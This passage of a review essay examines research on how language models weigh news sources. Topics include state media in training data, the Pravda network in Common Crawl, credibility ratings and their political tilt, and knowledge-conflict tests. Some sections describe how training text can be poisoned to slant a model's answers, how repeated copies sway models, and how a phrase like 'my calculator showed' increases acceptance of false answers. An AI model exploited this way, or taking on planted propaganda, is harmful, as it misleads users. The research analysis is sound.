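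After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time when questioned in Chinese. The other two sets of documents had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages answered that it is, but the version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy. The scripted and unscripted news were both in Chinese and covered similar events, so language and subject matter can't explain the difference between their effects.

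This experiment is the paper's best evidence of causation, because the researchers controlled the training text. But companies train their models differently. The researchers trained Llama 2 on the state articles last, and later text influences a model more than earlier text. Llama 2's training data also contained little other Chinese text to offset the articles. Companies train commercial models on state articles mixed with other text, so the effect on those models could be much smaller.

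### The same question in two languages

The extra training had its largest effect on answers in Chinese, followed by languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese. If commercial models have absorbed state media in the same way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that both were in the same language. Nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which language the question had been asked in. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time on questions about China, but only 52.8 percent of the time on other questions, which is no better than chance.

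The researchers repeated the test on more models, using a language model as the judge. The Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer about China in 72.6 percent of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude 3 Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The fifth study found similar results using questions that real people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party, 822 from records of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

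For the sixth study, the researchers chose 37 countries that each have at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language, so that one government's media would dominate the text in that language. They asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its national language favoured its government, compared with the answers in English. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English or slightly less so.

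The last three studies measure how favourable the answers are, not how accurate. English-language coverage of a foreign government can be unfair, and a more favourable answer in that government's language may sometimes be more accurate. The language gap still shows that something other than reliability is affecting the answers. Xi Jinping's record doesn't change with the language of the question, so an assistant that weighed its sources by their accuracy would give much the same account in each language.

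Another possible explanation for the gap is that people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English do, with or without censorship. But ordinary patriotism wouldn't explain why scripted news changed Llama 2 more than unscripted news did, and it could explain the pattern across countries only if it were strongest where the press is least free. The pattern across countries could also have other causes, since countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text in their language is available for training. Waight and colleagues concede that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own", but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six studies together. That seems right, although the studies establish the direction of the effect better than its size.

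The effect doesn't require censorship or bad intentions. In a smaller study of national vaccination schedules, the researchers found signs that public health authorities influence models in the same way, especially where few people outside the country speak its language. An institution seems to gain influence by publishing a lot of consistently worded text, whether or not it is accurate. State media also have an advantage because they are usually free to read, while many independent outlets charge readers or try to keep their work out of training data. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), an essay for the political science site Good Authority, the researchers write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, but expect them to try.

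The companies had retired most of these models by the time the paper appeared, so the researchers repeated the work on newer ones and published the results on a companion website. *Model Audit* (2026) covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer was the more favourable one in 59 percent of comparisons, but only because its English answers were also strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* (2026) compares the models with one another within each language, and DeepSeek's model was the most favourable to China in both. A model that answers similarly in both languages has therefore not necessarily corrected for state media.

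*Cross-National Audit* (2026) found the same relationship with press freedom in the newer models. Both replications exclude questions that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original paper kept them. The exclusion matters most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused 33.6 percent of the questions in the cross-country test, compared with 2.5 percent for GPT-5.5.

In *Memorization Evidence* (2026), newer and larger models completed more of the state phrases than older ones did. Changes in the test may explain part of the increase. The newer models were instructed to continue the text without comment and could write replies four times as long. The scoring software now accepts a match anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply has more chances to contain one.

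### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

Russia's Pravda network may be entering training data as well as search results. *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) describes a search for the network's pages in the web archive Common Crawl by DFRLab, which investigates influence operations and is part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny number beside the about two billion pages in each monthly release, but the articles concentrate on a few subjects, and there may be little other material on some of them.

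The investigators couldn't test whether a model had learned from the Pravda pages. They gave a model the first sentence of an article and checked whether it reproduced the rest, which only works well with a base model, one with no post-training. Few large base models are public, and the one they used, Llama 3.1 405B, has training data that ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles.

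Llama did reproduce some older propaganda. In January 2023 the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article repeating the false story of American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, and Llama continued it almost word for word. But Llama reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages in 2023. Common Crawl had mostly saved empty pages from the sites of Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, because they load their articles with a script that its software doesn't run.

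The number of archived pages is therefore a poor guide to what a model learns. Developers filter and deduplicate the archive before training, and one article copied many times may influence a model more than thousands of different articles. DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers, but its evidence does not justify that much confidence. It recommends that developers remove known propaganda from public archives before training on them. This is worth doing, but the Chinese results suggest that copies on unrelated sites would remain in the data.

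### Whether models know which outlets are reliable

A model trained on a lot of propaganda could still discount it if the model had also learned which outlets are unreliable. Web text contains plenty of material about this, from encyclopedia entries to press criticism. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested how well models can use this material. Their revised version of February 2025 covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three sizes of Llama 3.1.

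In one study, researchers gave nine models only the web address of a news site and asked each for a credibility rating between 0 and 1, or −1 if it had no knowledge of the site. The test covered 7,523 sites that had a score in Lin and colleagues' composite of human ratings and were still in use, according to a web traffic ranking. Only 3,077 sites received a rating from all nine models. The larger models from each company declined more often, mainly on obscure sites, and the smaller ones made more obvious mistakes. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Declining is better than guessing, but it means that models help least in a data void, where most of the sites are obscure.

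On the sites that all nine models rated, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another and 0.50 with the human experts. The rankings therefore contain some information about reliability, but they match each other much more closely than they match the experts' rankings. Yang and Menczer suspect that this is because the companies train their models on much of the same text. If so, agreement among models is only weak evidence that a rating is correct, and a developer would gain little by averaging the ratings of several models.

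A correlation of 0.50 is weaker than it looks, because the composite averages out some of the disagreements between individual raters and should be easier to match than any one of them. But some pairs of human raters in Lin and colleagues' comparison agreed even less. The models' ratings might serve as a rough warning about a site that no human has rated, but they are too inaccurate to replace human ratings where those exist.

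### A tilt to the left, and how to measure it

Yang and Menczer also looked for political bias, using 2,683 sites for which they knew the mix of Democrats and Republicans who had shared them on Twitter. Human experts rate the left-leaning sites in this sample higher than the right-leaning ones, so Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's before comparing the two groups. Seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites by a statistically significant amount. The exceptions were GPT-4 and o1-mini.

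Subtracting the experts' ratings from the model's is the right idea, but it doesn't fully separate political slant from real differences in reliability. Suppose experts give left-leaning sites an average of 0.8 and right-leaning ones 0.6. A model with no political slant might distinguish less sharply than the experts do between good and bad sites, and give the two groups 0.75 and 0.65. The differences are then −0.05 for the left and +0.05 for the right, so a neutral model appears to favour the right. More generally, if a neutral model's ratings rise by b for each one-point rise in the experts' ratings, and the experts' averages for the two groups differ by d, the false gap between the groups is (1 − b) × d.

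This error probably made any tilt to the left look smaller, and seven models showed one anyway. The error has this effect unless b exceeds 1, which, with a correlation of about 0.50, requires the model's ratings to be at least about twice as spread out as the experts'. The size of the tilt is unclear because the paper compares models by their t-statistics, which indicate how unlikely a gap is to have arisen by chance, and in a sample this size even a small gap can be significant.

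A harder problem is that the experts' ratings serve as the standard of accuracy. If the experts are unfair to conservative outlets, a model that shares their unfairness will appear neutral, while an accurate model will appear biased if they have been too lenient with those outlets. Yang and Menczer showed that most of the models were to the left of the experts, but not that the models rated right-leaning outlets lower than their accuracy warranted.

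One added sentence was enough to change the tilt. When told that they identified as Republican, all nine models favoured right-leaning sites, and when told that they identified as Democrat, all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning ones. In the "Independent" role, five models showed no significant tilt and four still favoured the left. In this role, every model's ratings also agreed better with the experts' ratings than they did with no role, and averaging the ratings from all three roles worked about equally well. Such a sentence can therefore make a model's ratings less partisan and somewhat more accurate. It can also do the opposite, so an assistant that adapts to its user's politics might change how it rates news outlets.

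Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Decoding AI Judgment*. They showed Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B the homepage text of 2,302 news sites, about half of which NewsGuard had rated reliable, and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models identified 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable sites, but they also marked too many reliable sites as unreliable. GPT-4o mini did so for a third of them.

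To see whether politics affected these errors, the researchers grouped the sites by NewsGuard's verdict and political label. They drew 40 sites at random from each group, calculated how often each model disagreed with NewsGuard, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. All three models marked reliable right-leaning sites as unreliable substantially more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

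Comparing only sites with the same verdict removes much of the real difference in reliability, but not all of it, because a verdict of "reliable" covers every NewsGuard score from 60 to 100. If the reliable right-leaning sites mostly score in the 60s and 70s and the reliable left-leaning ones in the 90s, a model with no political bias would still make more mistakes about the right-leaning sites, because their scores are closer to the cutoff of 60.

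The models may have trouble judging borderline sites. Where Media Bias/Fact Check gave an outlet "high" or "low" credibility, the models agreed more than 90 percent of the time. Where it gave "medium", GPT-4o mini called 75 percent of the outlets unreliable, Llama 66 percent and Gemini about half. But Media Bias/Fact Check also deducts points for distance from the political centre, so the models may have been reacting to doubtful reporting, to politics or to both. Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning sites with nearly identical NewsGuard scores would have been a better test.

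The sample is also small. The smallest group had only about 40 sites, which leaves a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points, and drawing the same sites 10,000 times doesn't add new ones.

Loru and colleagues also asked the models which words on a homepage had decided their verdict. For unreliable sites, the most common answers included "Trump", "deep state" and "natural cures", and one model often gave "conservative". A conservative outlook isn't a fair reason to doubt a news site, though promoting natural cures is. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, however. The models relied largely on what they had learned about the outlets in training, and less on the homepage than one would expect. When the researchers supplied only the web address, Gemini's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed sites and false alarms, fell from 0.85 to 0.78,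 and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77.

Relying on an outlet's reputation is sensible if the people who shaped that reputation were fair. On the web, reputation partly reflects who writes about the outlet, and critics who dislike its politics will call it unreliable more often than its record warrants. Neither study can show how much of the tilt this explains, because neither group of researchers could inspect the commercial models' training data.

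### Opinions stored inside the model

More recent experiments have measured these reputations without asking a model for explanations. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed image-reading models screenshots of six neutral articles on subjects such as transport and public health, changing only the name of the newspaper at the top. They asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source and compared the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no". In their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the log-odds of "yes" ranged from 6.32 for the New York Times (about 560 to 1 in favour) to −4.59 for the National Enquirer (about 98 to 1 against).

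The model's ranking of the eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's factual ratings. That is much higher than the 0.50 Yang and Menczer found, but eight famous newspapers are an easier test than thousands of websites. With so few outlets, the plausible range for the correlation is also wide, from 0.26 to 1. The model's clearest mistake was to rate the Daily Mail too highly, placing it above the Daily Mirror, which Media Bias/Fact Check ranks higher. The Mail is the more conservative paper, so this error doesn't fit a simple prejudice against the right.

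Liao and Cao also located the model's opinion of a newspaper within its layers, the series of steps through which it processes its input. They copied the internal state produced by one newspaper's name into a run that used another's. This made almost no difference in about the first 60 percent of the layers, but from the nineteenth layer onward it carried the first paper's credibility over to the second. By adjusting the model's internal numbers there, they reduced how much the newspaper's name overrode the evidence in the article by 41 percent. The adjustment also worked on outlets they hadn't used to find it. A developer might one day correct a model's opinions of outlets this way, but someone would still have to decide which opinions are correct.

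*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models consistently prefer left-leaning and centrist outlets. When models had to select news stories, they chose fewer from a right-leaning perspective even without seeing the outlets' names, and adding the names increased the imbalance. Swapping the names between stories changed which stories the models chose, so the names themselves affect the choice. The test doesn't show whether this effect is unfair, since a preference for more accurate outlets would produce the same result if the right-leaning ones in the sample were less accurate.

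Both experiments found stronger preferences in larger models. In Liao and Cao, larger models also ranked the eight outlets more like humans did. Yang and Menczer found no such steady improvement across thousands of sites. Larger models may have stronger preferences among famous newspapers without having learned much more about other outlets.

### The lack of tests on current models

Published research has repeated the work on state media with the leading models of 2026, but not the large studies of outlet ratings. The closest to a repeat is *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt), which compared three models' ratings of 47 outlets with those of experts and of surveyed people from different political camps. The newest of these models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, dates from 2025. *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*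 (Prama and Islam, 2025) examined the question outside the United States, using nine models from the same three companies whose models Yang and Menczer had tested.

Current assistants may well rate outlets more accurately than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 did, and they can look up an unfamiliar site, though they won't necessarily do so. Loru and colleagues gave Gemini and GPT a web search tool and told them to set aside what they already knew about 71 outlets, but Gemini searched for only 23 percent of the outlets and GPT for 20 percent. Nobody has measured on a comparable scale whether today's assistants search more often, or whether they still rate outlets as further left than human raters do.

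## Controlled experiments: what models do when sources disagree

A model can rate a newspaper's reliability accurately without using that rating when it answers questions. Researchers test this by creating knowledge conflicts, in which two documents disagree or a document disagrees with what the model learned in training. They then change only the source of a claim, so any change in the answer must be due to the source.

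### One outlet against the model's own answer

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) ran about 670,000 trials of Learn2Discern, a test they built, on 13 models. In each trial, the model answers a numerical question, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. It then reads that a named news outlet gave a particular figure, and answers again.

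The 4,248 questions cover trivia, numerical common sense, American survey results, World Bank statistics and real search engine queries. To make the outlet's claim, the researchers multiplied the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three, so most claims were false. They chose 132 news outlets, 22 from each combination of three levels of popularity and two levels of reliability, using Lin and colleagues' composite of human ratings. They paired outlets with claims at random, so reliable outlets were as likely to be assigned a false figure as unreliable ones.

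The test measures two abilities. A model shows source discernment if it changes its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. The researchers measured this as the rank correlation between the size of the change and the outlet's reliability. A model shows truth discernment if it changes its answer more when a claim would bring that answer closer to the truth. Suppose the true answer is 40 and the model first says 70. Adopting a claim of 40 would bring its answer 30 closer to the truth, while adopting a claim of 80 would take it 10 further away, so the model should change its answer more for the claim of 40. The researchers also counted how often a model kept a correct answer when an outlet contradicted it. The table shows six of the 13 models.

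| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. GPT-5 had the best truth discernment but did worse than GPT-4o on sources. In matched comparisons, newer models consistently improved on truth but not on sources. Larger models mostly showed the same pattern, although GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were slightly better on sources than their smaller versions. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model judge whether a claim is plausible, but judging a source requires knowledge of particular outlets that training may not provide.

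An outlet's popularity had about twice as much influence on the models as its reliability, but both correlations were tiny, at 0.07 and 0.03. Even popularity accounted for only about half a percent of the variation in how far the models moved. For the most part, which outlet a claim came from made little difference.

A perfect score of 1 isn't the right target, so a score near zero is less damning than it looks. A model that is sure of an answer should keep it even if an excellent newspaper disagrees, and in almost half of the trials the models didn't change their answers. The correlation also compares changes in each question's own units, so a small revision to a national population ranks above a large revision to a percentage. A second measure avoids that problem by comparing two outlets that make the same claim about the same question. The models changed their answers more for the more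 reliable outlet in 51 or 52 percent of these pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Ties count as half, which pulls the figure towards 50. But even if 60 percent of the pairs were ties, a result of 51.5 percent would mean that the models favored the more reliable outlet in only about 54 percent of the rest.

The models also used outside claims better on question sets where their own first answers were more accurate. This is a drawback for web search, which is meant to help where the model knows little.

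### Knowing the better source without following it

Low source discernment could mean that a model rates outlets inaccurately, or that it rates them accurately but doesn't use those ratings in its answers. To separate the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering and to change their answers accordingly. The models' average ratings correlated at 0.41 with the human composite, so they misjudged many outlets. How much they changed their answers correlated at only 0.089 with the human ratings, but at 0.46 with their own. The researchers conclude that both failures occur, since a model that fully used its own ratings would show a correlation well above 0.46.

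The 0.46 may even be too high. The models rated each outlet after seeing its claim, so they could have marked an outlet down because the claim looked absurd. If the ratings had reflected only the outlets' reputations, the changes should have correlated with the human ratings at about 0.41 × 0.46 = 0.19, but the actual correlation was less than half that. Asking for the rating before showing the claim would show whether the claims affected the ratings.

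Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, put each source's record in the prompt so that models would not have to rely on their own judgments of outlets. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios about matters such as schedules, locations and permissions. In the main test, two sources contradicted each other. Later checks had confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports, but only four of the other's eight. They asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which account it supported. They then swapped the two records. Under the ideal weighting rule, a source that is right half the time gets no weight, so the model should always follow the other one, and swapping the records should shift its choices by 100 percentage points.

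| Model | Identified the better record | Shift in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could identify the better source, but only some of them acted on that. The gap that Ashkinaze and colleagues found persists in some 2026 models and has closed in others, at least when the models are shown each source's record. GPT-6 Sol followed the rule exactly, while Qwen3.8-27B, also a recent model, ignored the records completely. A real assistant has a harder task than GPT-6 Sol did here, because web pages don't come with a count of their past errors.

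Instructions can narrow the gap. In Learn2Discern, telling models to rate the source first improved source discernment, though only to 0.089. A prompt that explained Bayesian updating also improved it, but made models change their answers too readily and abandon correct ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped models judge what was true but not which sources were reliable.

Zhang and colleagues got much larger effects with two of three Qwen models. Restating the relevant facts before the final question raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to 26 in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts in a structured list made little further difference. Adding a general principle for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout. The two larger models could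 therefore use the information they already had, but needed instructions for weighing it. Such instructions can't supply a track record that the model doesn't have, which may be why prompting achieved less in Learn2Discern.

Learn2Discern may be testing only how models treat hearsay, because the model has just the user's word that an outlet gave a figure. The researchers repeated the test on GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, presenting each claim either as a search result or as something the model had confirmed by web search. Source discernment stayed between 0.002 and 0.037. These smaller tests have a margin of error of about 0.04, so they rule out a large improvement but not a slight one.

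### Invented sources and repeated claims

Experiments with invented sources have found clearer preferences. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities. They showed each model two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, and attributed the tables to invented newspapers, government agencies, private individuals or social media accounts. No model could have learned about these entities or sources in training. The researchers measured how much the source labels changed the probability each model gave to each answer.

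All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Overall, they preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven ranked both agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. All the models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, which fits the small preference for popularity in Learn2Discern.

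This order is only a rough guide to reliability. It would work well for a question about a national census but badly for one about a massacre by that nation's army. Schuster and colleagues don't recommend it as an ideal, and they point out that special interests can capture institutions.

Repetition reversed the models' preference for a government agency over social media users. When the researchers compared the agency's table with two identical tables from two users, the models' preferences shifted by 34 points on average, and all 13 models favored the users. When a single table carried both users' names, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favored the agency. Showing one user's table twice produced a shift of 30 points, and every model favored the user. The models were therefore responding much more to the repeated text than to the number of people behind it. An operation like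 the Pravda network would exploit this mistake of counting copies as independent reports.

Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases didn't restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues therefore tried fine-tuning, a small amount of additional training, on Gemma 3 4B. They trained a copy of the model to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once, while keeping its other answers unchanged. The training examples used only newspapers and individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media accounts.

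The remedy worked well when combined with an instruction to consider credibility. Before training, repeating a table with no source shifted the model's preference away from a government agency by 45.9 points. After training, the shift was 9.6 points, which is 79.2 percent smaller. The model also kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the agency over an unnamed source. Against social media accounts, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

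Those results come from one small model and from word-for-word copies, which ordinary software could have removed. Propagandists can reword a claim for each site, which the experiment didn't test. A model could also learn to ignore real corroboration, even though two witnesses to the same event should count for more than one.

Zhang and colleagues tested that distinction by stating where each report came from. Repeating a report shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points, and having a second person pass on the same report shifted them by 6. Replacing that secondhand report with the second person's own observation shifted them by 59 points. This pattern is close to how a careful reader would respond. The same replacement shifted choices by 75 points in GPT-5.4, which had largely ignored the sources' track records, and by 42 in GPT-6 Sol.

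Newer models can therefore avoid counting copied reports as independent evidence when a prompt identifies the copies. News articles often don't reveal where a claim came from, so an assistant would first have to trace its source. The models' behaviour also depended on the setting. In another part of the test, which also varied the sources' records and the quality of their evidence, making the reports independent changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than 1 point.

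### Spotting a bad figure and using it anyway

A model can also judge a source by the quality of what it reports. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this on six models with a simulated workplace chat in which four sources estimate the same quantity. In one scenario, an analyst reports that 75 percent of customers stayed with a company, based on 2,400 customers, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03 percent. That interval is impossibly narrow for 2,400 customers. It should run from about 73.3 to 76.7 percent, more than 50 times as wide.

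When the researchers showed the models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the specific error at least 95 percent of the time. But no model caught an impossible p-value in a marketing scenario more than 23 percent of the time, and detection rates for an implausibly high correlation in a public health scenario ranged from 20 to 97 percent. The models also criticised every valid claim under the same instructions, so their criticism was weak evidence that a claim was flawed unless it named the right error.

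In the chat, the models mostly stopped acting on these errors. Pradhan and Goley scored each final estimate from 0 (matching the average of the other sources) to 1 (matching the analyst's figure). A plausible description of the analyst's method raised the score, and adding valid statistics raised it further. Adding impossible statistics instead raised it about 74 percent as much as adding valid ones, although they should not have raised it at all.

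In the customer scenario, the models whose reasoning was visible to the researchers questioned the interval in 12 to 29 percent of cases, but still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of those. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described one interval as suspiciously narrow but still gave the analyst "significant weight". Its final estimate was 52 to 55 percent, compared with 49 from the analyst and about 82 from the others.

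Pradhan and Goley then tried warnings. A general instruction to think critically had almost no effect. An instruction to check whether each source's statistics were consistent lowered trust in the impossible figures, but all six models also trusted valid figures less. Finally, they gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for. The table shows how closely the models followed the analyst with and without the checklist.

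| Model | Impossible figures, no warning | Valid figures, no warning | Impossible figures, checklist | Valid figures, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

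Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings make models more suspicious in general rather than more discerning. That is a little too pessimistic about the checklist, which widened the gap between the influence of valid and impossible figures in all six models. In GPT-5.4, it nearly halved the influence of impossible figures and barely changed that of valid ones. But it also made Sonnet follow valid figures much less, and made Qwen and OLMo follow impossible ones more. Nobody could rely on such a checklist in practice, because it requires knowing the error in advance.

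Kawada and Kellis found the same gap between checking an answer and using it in mathematics, logic and science. They asked models to check a proposed answer and, separately, to solve the problem with that answer in view. On logic puzzles, the models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the wrong answers that they had rejected when asked to check them. They were also more likely to accept a wrong answer from a tool than from a user. When the answer came from a user, they accepted it more often if the user wrote "my calculator showed" rather than "I believe". Anyone who controls the text can easily exploit this extra trust by adding such a phrase.

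A proposed answer also had more influence if the model already found it plausible. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65 percent of the time when someone else proposed it, compared with 6 percent for similar wrong answers. After seeing a suggestion, the nine models tested on arithmetic gave their initial leanings only 20 to 65 percent of the weight that Bayes' rule requires. Whether a wrong suggestion helped or hurt accuracy depended on how much the model knew. On problems it almost never solved alone, a wrong answer close to the right one raised its accuracy from 0.4 to 15.6 percent. On another group of problems, the same kind of suggestion cut its accuracy from 76 to 22 percent.

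These results don't involve news, but they suggest how training and search could combine to spread a falsehood. If propaganda in the training text has made a false claim seem plausible, the model may readily accept the claim when a retrieved page repeats it, even if it would reject the same claim when asked to check it.

### Outlet names and the choice of news

Assistants also choose which stories to show. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* tested this with 12 models, most of them small. The researchers gave them news stories with the same content under different outlets' names and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Several models had strong, consistent preferences, which must have come from the names because the content was the same.

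The researchers then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents coverage from the left, the centre and the right side by side. The models had to choose one of three articles about each event, and they chose right-leaning articles even less often when they saw the outlets' names. When the researchers attached the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets to the right-leaning articles, models with strong outlet preferences often chose those articles. Much of the apparent preference for left-leaning content was therefore a preference for certain outlets, but not all of it, since some imbalance remained without names.

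An instruction not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes increased it. How often an outlet appears in training text doesn't explain the preference. In ten large collections of this text, Fox News often appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards", but the models ranked it low. CNN and the BBC appeared alongside the phrase less often, yet ranked high. The models may have learned from what people wrote about these outlets rather than how often they wrote it, but the researchers didn't establish the cause.

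The experiment also gives a reason to doubt studies that ask models which outlets they trust instead of observing how they handle news. A model's stated ranking of sources often differed from the one its choices implied. GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, seemed to favour accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts when choosing stories. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences in 195 cases and found that the two significantly contradicted each other in 38.

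### Why some experiments find strong preferences and others almost none

How much a source's reputation affects a model's answer depends partly on the model's prior knowledge. Suppose a good reputation multiplies the odds of a source's claim by 1.65, a weight of 0.5. If the model assigns two answers equal probability, the reputation raises the probability of that source's answer from 50 to 62 percent, enough to decide a forced choice every time. If the model gives the claim a 1 percent chance, the reputation raises it only to 1.6 percent, and the answer doesn't change. When the facts are invented, a model starts near even odds. Many claims in Learn2Discern gave figures two or three times the true value, so a rough idea of the answer was good reason to reject them, whoever made them.

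Schuster and colleagues also recorded the probabilities of the two answers, which can reveal a preference too weak to change what a user would read, while Learn2Discern recorded only the final number. They compared very different sources, such as a civil registry and an anonymous account, whereas every source in Learn2Discern was a news outlet. Unlike a question about a percentage, a question about journalistic standards prompts a model to consider the outlet's name.

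A model can also have strong preferences and still score low on source discernment, which only counts preferences that match the human ratings. For example, a model that strongly favoured famous outlets over obscure ones would score poorly if fame and accuracy were unrelated, as they nearly were by design in Learn2Discern.

A model may also treat a source's reputation as irrelevant to the question. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a description of two villagers who forecast the level of a river, one correct in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six trusted the better forecaster more on new forecasts, by 16 to 41 points on a 100-point scale. Five also trusted that villager more on natural explanations of other events, such as goat pens causing a fever, by 18 to 30 points, but by at most 6 points on explanations involving spirits. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B,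 applied the villagers' records to river forecasts and almost nothing else.

Spiritual explanations started near zero, so they could hardly fall further. Guan therefore repeated the test in a village where people believe spirits exist. The gap remained in four of the five models and disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B. Models can also adjust for a source's field. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* reports that models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96 percent of the time for health papers and 19 percent of the time for computer vision papers.

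This kind of adjustment is often sensible, and it makes the Learn2Discern result harder to interpret. A newspaper's record on politics may be little help in judging its figure for the number of teachers in Haiti in 1984. It could be reasonable, in some cases, that the outlet had little effect on the models' answers, because general news ratings may not apply to such questions. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that credibility can depend on the claim, but no large set of ratings by outlet and subject exists.

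### What these tests leave out

Invented sources have no politics, so experiments that use them can't test for partisan bias in weighting. A model might correctly weigh a source in a fictional village that was right 18 times out of 20, yet still discount an equally accurate newspaper because of its politics. Numerical questions are also a limited test, because few people have a political stake in an old teacher-pupil ratio, and a number leaves no room for the selective quotation or loaded description that make up much of the dispute over news. Learn2Discern used real outlets, which do have political leanings, but grouped them only by reliability and popularity. The AllSides test recorded outlets' politics but didn't match the outlets for accuracy.

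To test for partisan bias, researchers could pair outlets that have equally good records but opposite politics, attribute conflicting accounts of an event to them, and then swap the names. The event should be one whose facts were later established. A fair model would side with each outlet equally often. The test should also include reports that embarrass an outlet's own side. These deserve more weight than attacks on its opponents, and a model that gave them more weight would look biased in a test that didn't account for this.

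Most of these experiments also force the model to choose an answer. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10 percent, even when they should have abstained because the two tables were equally plausible and they had no information about the sources.

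## Tests of methods for weighting sources by reliability

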